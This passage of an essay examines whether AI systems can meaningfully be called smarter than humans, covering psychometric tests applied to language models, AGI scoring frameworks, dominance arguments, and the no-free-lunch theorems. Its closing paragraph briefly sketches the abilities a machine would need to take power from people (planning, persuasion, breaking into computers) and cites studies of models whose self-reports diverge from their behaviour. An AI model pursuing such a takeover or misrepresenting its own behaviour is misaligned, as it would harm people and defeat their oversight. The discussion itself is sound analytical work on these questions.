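A site called AI IQ assigns IQs to AI models without giving them an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes how the site uses "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" to convert scores on benchmarks for mathematics, programming and other subjects into IQs, and limits how much an easy or contaminated benchmark can raise the result. This may be a sensible way to compare models, but the link to human IQ depends on how somebody drew the curves, not on how a sample of people did on the benchmarks.

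### Small changes in wording

A person's score on a reasoning test shouldn't depend much on whether the instructions end in a colon or a full stop. To see how much such details affect language models, de Langis and colleagues wrote each task in 30 ways, combining three phrasings of the instructions with ten styles of punctuation, spacing and capitalization. On the harder tasks, accuracy varied widely between versions.

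The wording even affected which model scored higher. When Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by at least ten percentage points under one version of the prompt, there was a 16% chance that another version would reverse the result by at least as much. A researcher who used a single prompt could therefore have been wrong about which model was better. Averaging over many versions, as de Langis and colleagues do, makes this less likely.

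A model's scores can also depend on the language of the test. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models psychological scales in eight languages and found that for 43 of 112 categories, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. Translation can change how people respond too. Psychologists therefore check a translated test on a new sample before comparing countries, but most people who publish scores for models skip this check.

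Wording effects can hide ability as well as exaggerate it. In one of de Langis and colleagues' tasks, models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for the opposite response, the models were right only about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with at least 93% for people. The models may be unable to ignore distractions, or, as the researchers point out, they may have trouble working out which letter is in the middle. They also had to answer without reasoning first, to match the time pressure on people.

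### When one skill no longer implies another

A human test can mislead even if the questions are new and the wording is fair, because we use it to draw conclusions about skills it doesn't cover. The bar exam doesn't check whether candidates invent court cases, because human candidates rarely do, and a law graduate who passes almost certainly knows better. Sühr and colleagues contrast the publicity about AI passing the bar exam with the case of three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing fake, AI-generated cases.

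Hou and colleagues tested whether abilities group together in AI models as psychologists expect. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups: working memory, control of attention and impulses, memory for events, social reasoning, and awareness of one's own knowledge. If these groups apply to models, a model's score on one task should help predict its scores on others in the same group, beyond what its general level predicts. The psychological groups did no better at this than random groups of the same sizes. No one set of people has taken all 13 tasks, so we don't know how well the groups would predict human scores.

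The models' scores shared a dimension closely tied to model size, similar to the general factor in other studies of AI. But larger models weren't consistently more like humans, so AI systems can have a real general factor that differs from the human g.

Machines can also make the same kind of error as people for a different reason. In one memory task, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models sometimes wrongly report a match for lures, which are letters that resemble a correct match. But the models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that matched nothing, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who looked only at the lures might have concluded that models remember letters the way people do.

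The clearest failures of invariance involve questionnaires about attitudes and personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises research in which models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that either current models lack human personality or the tests measure something else in them. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

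*MindShift* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It used prompts to push models towards particular traits, then gave them the MMPI, a long-established personality inventory. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and the inventory's built-in checks for inconsistent answers identified models whose results weren't reliable. This shows that a large model can keep to an assigned trait while answering a questionnaire. Jung and colleagues set a harder test by checking whether a model's answers predict what it does elsewhere.

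These results don't transfer directly to tests of ability. A model can call itself honest without being honest, but if it solves a new puzzle, it has really succeeded at that task. It's unclear what else we can conclude from its score.

### Defining AGI by human abilities

Some researchers use models of human ability to assess AI despite these problems. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the hierarchy behind most major intelligence tests. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. They describe tasks rather than supply a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them.

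| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
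| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; don't make up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Neither is close to the best systems now, so there is no official score for any current model.

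The table shows where a system is weak. GPT-5 knew more mathematics than most educated adults but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, and a single IQ score would have hidden this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging the ten scores into a total hides imbalances and the weaknesses that limit a system most.

The list of abilities and their weights are also choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that psychologists didn't develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to reach a verdict on AI, but points out that adapting the tests to machines and weighting them were later decisions. A comparison with Gardner's list shows how much these choices matter. Gardner counts musical, interpersonal and bodily skill as three of eight intelligences, whereas the adapted tests give 2 points out of 100 to rhythm and musical judgment,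 2 to understanding what other people think, and none to physical skill.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that evidence from humans can't show whether the adapted tasks measure the same thing in machines. The zero for long-term storage is an example. In a person, such a low score would be a sign of severe amnesia, and the person would struggle to hold any job. But the score alone doesn't show whether a program that saves notes to a file and searches them would cope quite well or keep missing things because it didn't know what to search for.

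Finally, the scale stops at 100. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that has mastered calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they want to define human-level AI, but it means their scale can't show whether a machine is superintelligent.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) gives a different list. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

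Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty of an AI system with several kinds of task that its developers haven't seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This method would avoid many of the problems with contamination and wording.

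It also measures higher levels of performance than the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but it still has a limit. If a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, the percentiles wouldn't show whether it was slightly better than nearly everyone in the sample or a thousand times better.

The framework tries to avoid assuming that machines work the way humans do. Psychologists separate short-term from long-term memory because human brains have different mechanisms for them, but Burnell and colleagues think this distinction may not be relevant to AI. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of the mechanism. They also expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities missing from the list, such as sensing their surroundings with laser pulses, which some machines can already do.

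So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build more. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some jobs that most people can do, but they say researchers still need to show this.

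### Tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from human traits. They compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean the robot has died. They want researchers to find out how AI systems differ from one another, define traits that describe those differences, and build tests for those traits.

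This would be hard to do. Researchers would have to decide whether to treat a model as one person or a whole population, since it can play many characters. They would also need to keep up with systems that change every few months. A test built for machines may also be invalid. Even the questionnaire designed for language models showed a gap between how 25 models described themselves and how they behaved.

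Researchers can run experiments on AI models that would be impossible with humans. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times while varying the order of the answer choices, or train two models on identical data and change one other thing.

Sühr and colleagues also discuss the view that ordinary benchmarks are good enough because they can rank models reliably without measuring intelligence. When researchers rebuilt a well-known image-recognition test with new pictures, the programs' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues reply that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a similar one. This is a good reason not to conclude much from a single test, but a machine's results should still count if it beats people on hundreds of tests.

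### Measuring the work itself

The lack of measurement invariance is a problem for both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Citing an IQ of 150 as proof that a machine is smarter than nearly everybody relies on correlations found in people, and so does insisting that a machine must have each intelligence on a human list. For example, a list of human abilities might reasonably put vision before reading, because a sighted person needs good enough eyesight to read a printed page. But a language model receives text directly, so it can read without vision.

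A missing human ability matters if it leaves a machine unable to do some task, and the best way to find out is to give the machine that task. For example, we can run a program after the machine has tried to fix a fault in it, or have a computer check the machine's proof of a theorem. These checks don't require a theory of what intelligence consists of, or an assumption that the machine reached its answer as a person would. Although Burnell and colleagues are interested in cognitive tests, they say that such tests can't replace trying a system on the actual work it will do.

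Testing real work is also difficult. Somebody must choose the jobs, people and machines need the same tools and information to be compared, and success at a hundred jobs doesn't guarantee success at the next. But Bostrom defined superintelligence by how well a system performs across domains, and we can measure performance in a domain without knowing whether the machine has working memory, interpersonal intelligence or g.

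## Whether many dimensions rule out a ranking

Even if all the evidence against Gardner is mistaken, and intelligence consists of eight independent abilities in both people and machines, that establishes only the first two steps of the pluralist objection. Its proponents must still show that separate abilities therefore have no common scale, and that without one, no machine can be, or will be, smarter than humans.

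### Being ahead on every ability

Felten answered Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs different skills to run, throw, hit accurately, hit with power, and tell balls from strikes. Felten wrote on the CITP Blog that every centre fielder in the major leagues is still better at the job than he is, because each of them is far better at every part of it. That ranking doesn't depend on how much throwing counts compared with running.

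This relation is called *dominance*. One ability profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Dominance requires a scale for each ability but not a common scale across abilities. Kelly and Gardner both accept comparisons within a single ability, so they have to accept that a machine could be "smarter than humans" in this sense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same reply to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

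One of Felten's readers objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but don't understand intelligence as well. That makes dominance harder to confirm, since a machine might be behind on some ability that nobody has thought to test. The idea of dominance still makes sense, though, and our limited understanding is just as much of a problem for anyone who is sure that humans will stay ahead on something.

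Among people, dominance is rare. If eight abilities are independent, the chance that one randomly chosen person beats another on all eight is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \frac{1}{256}$$

A general factor raises the chance that one of two people is ahead on all eight abilities. Suppose every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. The gap between two people on ability $i$ then behaves like $u_i - u_0$, where $u_0$ to $u_8$ are nine independent draws from the same bell curve. (Any two gaps share $u_0$, which supplies half the variance of each, so they correlate at 0.5.) All eight gaps are positive only if $u_0$ is the smallest of the nine, which has a chance of 1 in 9. Either person could be the one ahead, so one dominates the other in 2 pairs out of 9. In the other 7, who ranks higher depends on how the abilities are weighted.

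Pluralists are therefore right about most comparisons between two people, and they would be right even if Spearman's g were as strong as he thought these abilities required. But this is because people are close together relative to how uneven they are. A machine need not be close to us. If it were 3 standard deviations above the human average on all eight abilities (145 on an IQ-style scale), about one person in 740 would beat it on any given ability. Even with independent abilities, the share of people who beat it on at least one is only

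$$1 - 0.99865^8 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1%. If the abilities correlate, the share is smaller still, because some of the people who beat it on one ability are the same people who beat it on another.

One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, and they include the best in every field. To be ahead of nearly all of them, a machine would need to be about 6 standard deviations above the human average on each ability. On a bell curve, only about eight people in the world would score higher on any one ability, though nobody knows whether the curve is accurate that far out. Adding abilities raises the lead a machine needs, but by much less than one might expect. With 1,000 independent abilities, about 74% of people would beat a machine at 3 standard deviations on at least one ability, but only about one person in 3,500 would beat a machine at 5.

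Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody the multiple-intelligences argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* by applying it to size. They conclude that because there are infinitely many measures of largeness, any future machine will surely be larger than us on some and smaller on others. The mistake is to assume that many measures must give different rankings.

Felten concludes, more modestly, that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will pass humans on one dimension after another rather than all at once. For a long time, humans and machines would each be better at some things.

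### When each side is better at something

Russell accepts that some comparisons of intelligence are quite meaningless, such as one between AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Google's search engine. When each of two systems is better at some abilities, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each ability counts.

Take a person who scores 100 on each of four abilities and a machine that scores 140, 140, 140 and 60, and assume that the scores really do mean the same thing for both. If the fourth ability has weight $w$ and the other three share the rest, the machine's composite score is

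$$140(1 - w) + 60w = 140 - 80w$$

The person's composite score is 100 whatever the weights. With equal weights, the machine wins by 120 to 100, and the person comes out ahead only if the fourth ability gets more than half the total weight. If that ability is dealing with other people, someone choosing a nursery teacher probably should give it that much.

The choice of weights becomes less important as the machine's weak point improves:

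| Machine's score on the fourth ability | Weight above which the person is ahead |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50% |
| 80 | 67% |
| 95 | 89% |
| 105 | None |

Once the machine passes 100 on the fourth ability, no weights can put the person ahead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the best case against composite scores. They imagine a researcher who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights the types, and combines a system's results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at anything important. "Model X" might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but they think there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

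Their worry about sorting the tasks is as serious as their worry about weighting them. In the example above, somebody might split the fourth ability into five and give the machine 60 on each. With eight equally weighted abilities, the machine's average falls to (3 × 140 + 5 × 60) ÷ 8 = 90, which puts the person ahead although neither of them has changed. No fact about the world determines whether tact, comforting, teasing, bargaining and keeping secrets are one ability or five.

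But "always" is too strong. When the machine scores 95 on its worst ability, Model Y has to give that ability almost nine-tenths of the weight, which hardly seems as plausible as equal weights. When the machine scores higher on every ability, every model that rewards higher scores will rank it higher.

A critic can still add tasks to the list, such as recognising a particular woman's footsteps on the stairs, which her daughter can do better than a machine that has never heard them. But if any task can be added, nothing dominates anything else. Even an adult doesn't dominate a toddler, because the toddler knows better where she hid the car keys. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by counting only "domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that list human-centred, and it is, but it's the right list for asking whether machines will outdo people at the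 things people care about.

### Whether a machine can be good at everything

So a machine could in principle be smarter than humans even if pluralism is true. The objection might still hold as a forecast that no machine will ever be smarter than humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that limits in data and optimisation, as well as the difference in architecture, give reason to expect lasting human strengths, such as reliably interpreting everyday scenes and using one's hands. The point about data is a good one, because the internet is full of text but hardly anyone has recorded what a plumber's fingers feel while tightening a joint. This lack of data could keep people ahead for years, though it could stop mattering once enough robots are collecting it.

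Kelly gives a more general reason. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes on The Technium. "You can only have tradeoffs." He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things passably but none very well, and he thinks such a mind could never outperform specialised minds.

Suppose Kelly is right about trade-offs, and every machine has 560 points to divide among four abilities. A specialist could put 400 into one ability. A generalist that puts 140 into each will lose to the specialist in each field, but it will still beat a person who has 100 in each. Kelly's maxim compares machines with machines, but the objection depends on comparing machines with people. Trade-offs would prevent a machine from beating people at everything only if human brains were already so close to the limit that any gain in one ability required a loss in another.

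Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Calculators and chess programs are evidence that humans are not the limit for some abilities. For the rest, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, when a data centre has neither restriction.

It is also unclear how much worse a machine performs at one task when it must handle many. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that task. They doubt that an AI that also folds laundry could match it, unless the AI "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each task to a different part of itself. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because a system with one part for proteins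 and another for laundry is still a single system to anyone who wants both done.

Recent comparisons between general and specialised models point in both directions:

- In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about real scientific experiments, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. Four is a small number, and the groups may differ in size and age as well as in breadth.
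- *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a large general model with a specialist biology model trained on the same underlying data. On one task about the fluorescence of proteins, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. But the general model was also bigger, and its developers had rewritten its data in more fluent prose, so breadth may not deserve all the credit.
- *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) reports a win for a specialist. A model with only 14 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at questions that required chaining together several facts about the brain, by 88.0% to 82.2% on the longest chains. Gemini had no special training in neuroscience, and the paper expects that a model of its size would do better still with the same training.
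- *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of ten models did 10% to 30% worse when tested as general agents than in tests specific to one domain. This is the clearest evidence here that breadth has a price, although the models are now old.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. No specialist, human or machine, had managed this. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also reports. Its breadth seems to have helped, because the proof solved a problem in geometry with advanced tools from number theory, and this connection surprised many mathematicians who work on such geometry and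 had thought about the problem.

None of this adds up to a law that generalists win. It does count against Kelly's claim that they can't.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two methods of searching for the best solution to a problem perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

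A similar theorem covers learning from examples, and a very small case shows why it holds. A learner sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the third. One learner always guesses that the second digit will repeat, and another always guesses that it won't. There are eight possible sequences:

- The first learner is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111.
- The second is right about 001, 010, 101 and 110.

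Each learner gets four out of eight, and so would any other rule. The tie depends on all eight sequences being equally likely. If the digits record whether it rained on three successive days, and wet days tend to follow wet days, the first learner is better.

The assumption that all possible problems are equally likely is a very odd one to make about the real world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

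The exact condition is a little weaker. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) explains that search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's values among the possible solutions always gives another problem in the set. If one problem is to find the highest point on a map of the Alps, the set must also contain every map you could make by dividing the Alps into square metres and rearranging them. Walking uphill works quite well on the original map but is useless on nearly all the rearranged ones.

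Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look like random draws from all possible data. They used compression, because a computer can store data in less space only if the data contain some pattern. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits. Yet they could greatly compress the correct labels in several image collections and most of their data tables, which rules out random labelling with very high confidence.

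They also found that different fields share some of this structure. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained neural networks designed for vision on them. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had no spatial layout to use.

The fact that real problems aren't all equally likely doesn't refute the no-free-lunch theorems, and David Wolpert has complained about people who think it does. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he agrees that the theorems don't recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But showing that real problems aren't equally likely doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems it is used on, and anyone who recommends it has to argue that it does. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) likewise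 argues that anyone who proposes a different distribution of problems has to justify it.

That is a deep problem about learning from experience, and philosophers have worried about it since David Hume. It doesn't support the pluralist objection, because it applies to people too. Averaged over all possible sequences, Einstein would guess the third digit no better than a coin flip would. The theorems therefore can't show that humans will keep an advantage over machines.

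*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a version of the result that doesn't involve averages, in which every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. So no machine can be the best possible learner at everything. But the learner that beats it needn't be human, and the task needn't be one that anybody cares about. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably use the theorems against definitions of AGI that require a machine to be able to do everything computable, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires much less.

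### What different claims about AI require

Much of the dispute over "smarter than humans" assumes that important predictions about AI depend on the phrase, and some do. The claim that a machine is better than people in virtually all domains means that it comes close to dominating them, and one large gap, such as being unable to use its hands, might make the claim false.

Predictions that machines will replace workers don't depend on machines having every human ability. A firm hiring an accountant doesn't care whether the applicant can dance. A machine can also reduce employment without being able to do all of anyone's job. If it does nine-tenths of the work of each accountant in an office of ten, one person could do the rest, unless cheaper accounting leads customers to want more of it. But a single missing ability can protect a job completely if it is needed throughout the work, as physical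 care is in much of nursing.

Research needs a different set of abilities, and in mathematics a machine can succeed even when its abilities are very uneven. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

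A good lecturer could easily have beaten that attempt at explanation. Depending on how much weight one gives to explaining, one could rank the lecturer above or below Claude as a mathematician. The Riemann hypothesis is proved either way. (Alpöge worked on it too, so this isn't a case of a machine doing mathematics alone. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture came closer, since people chose the problem and checked the answer but OpenAI says the model found the proof autonomously.)

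The same reasoning applies to research on AI itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at *all* intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". But his argument depends only on that one activity, so it would apply equally to a machine that was superhuman at designing AI and hopeless at poetry. Kelly replies that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. He may be right that this would slow the process, but it would do so regardless of how many dimensions intelligence has.

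In their own forecast, Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that machines may become extremely proficient at the kinds of task in which graduate students and professors have traditionally taken pride, and most research consists of those tasks.

Russell makes a similar point about danger using chimpanzees, which he says probably have better short-term memory than humans, even on tasks designed for humans, such as recalling sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument, humans therefore aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because we allow it.

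Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reads Russell as showing that "smarter than chimps" is meaningful for all practical purposes. Kelly could still insist that we are merely different from chimpanzees. He would then need another word for whatever lets us decide what happens to their forests, and people who worry about AI could use that word to state their concern.

A machine can be far better than people in some domains without being dangerous. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, though Russell lists their harmlessness among the bad arguments for not worrying about AI. To take power from people, a machine would need to be good at several things, perhaps including planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and it would have to pursue goals that conflict with ours. The question is whether any machine will combine those particular abilities, which it could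 do while still being worse than a ten-year-old at other tasks, such as folding laundry.
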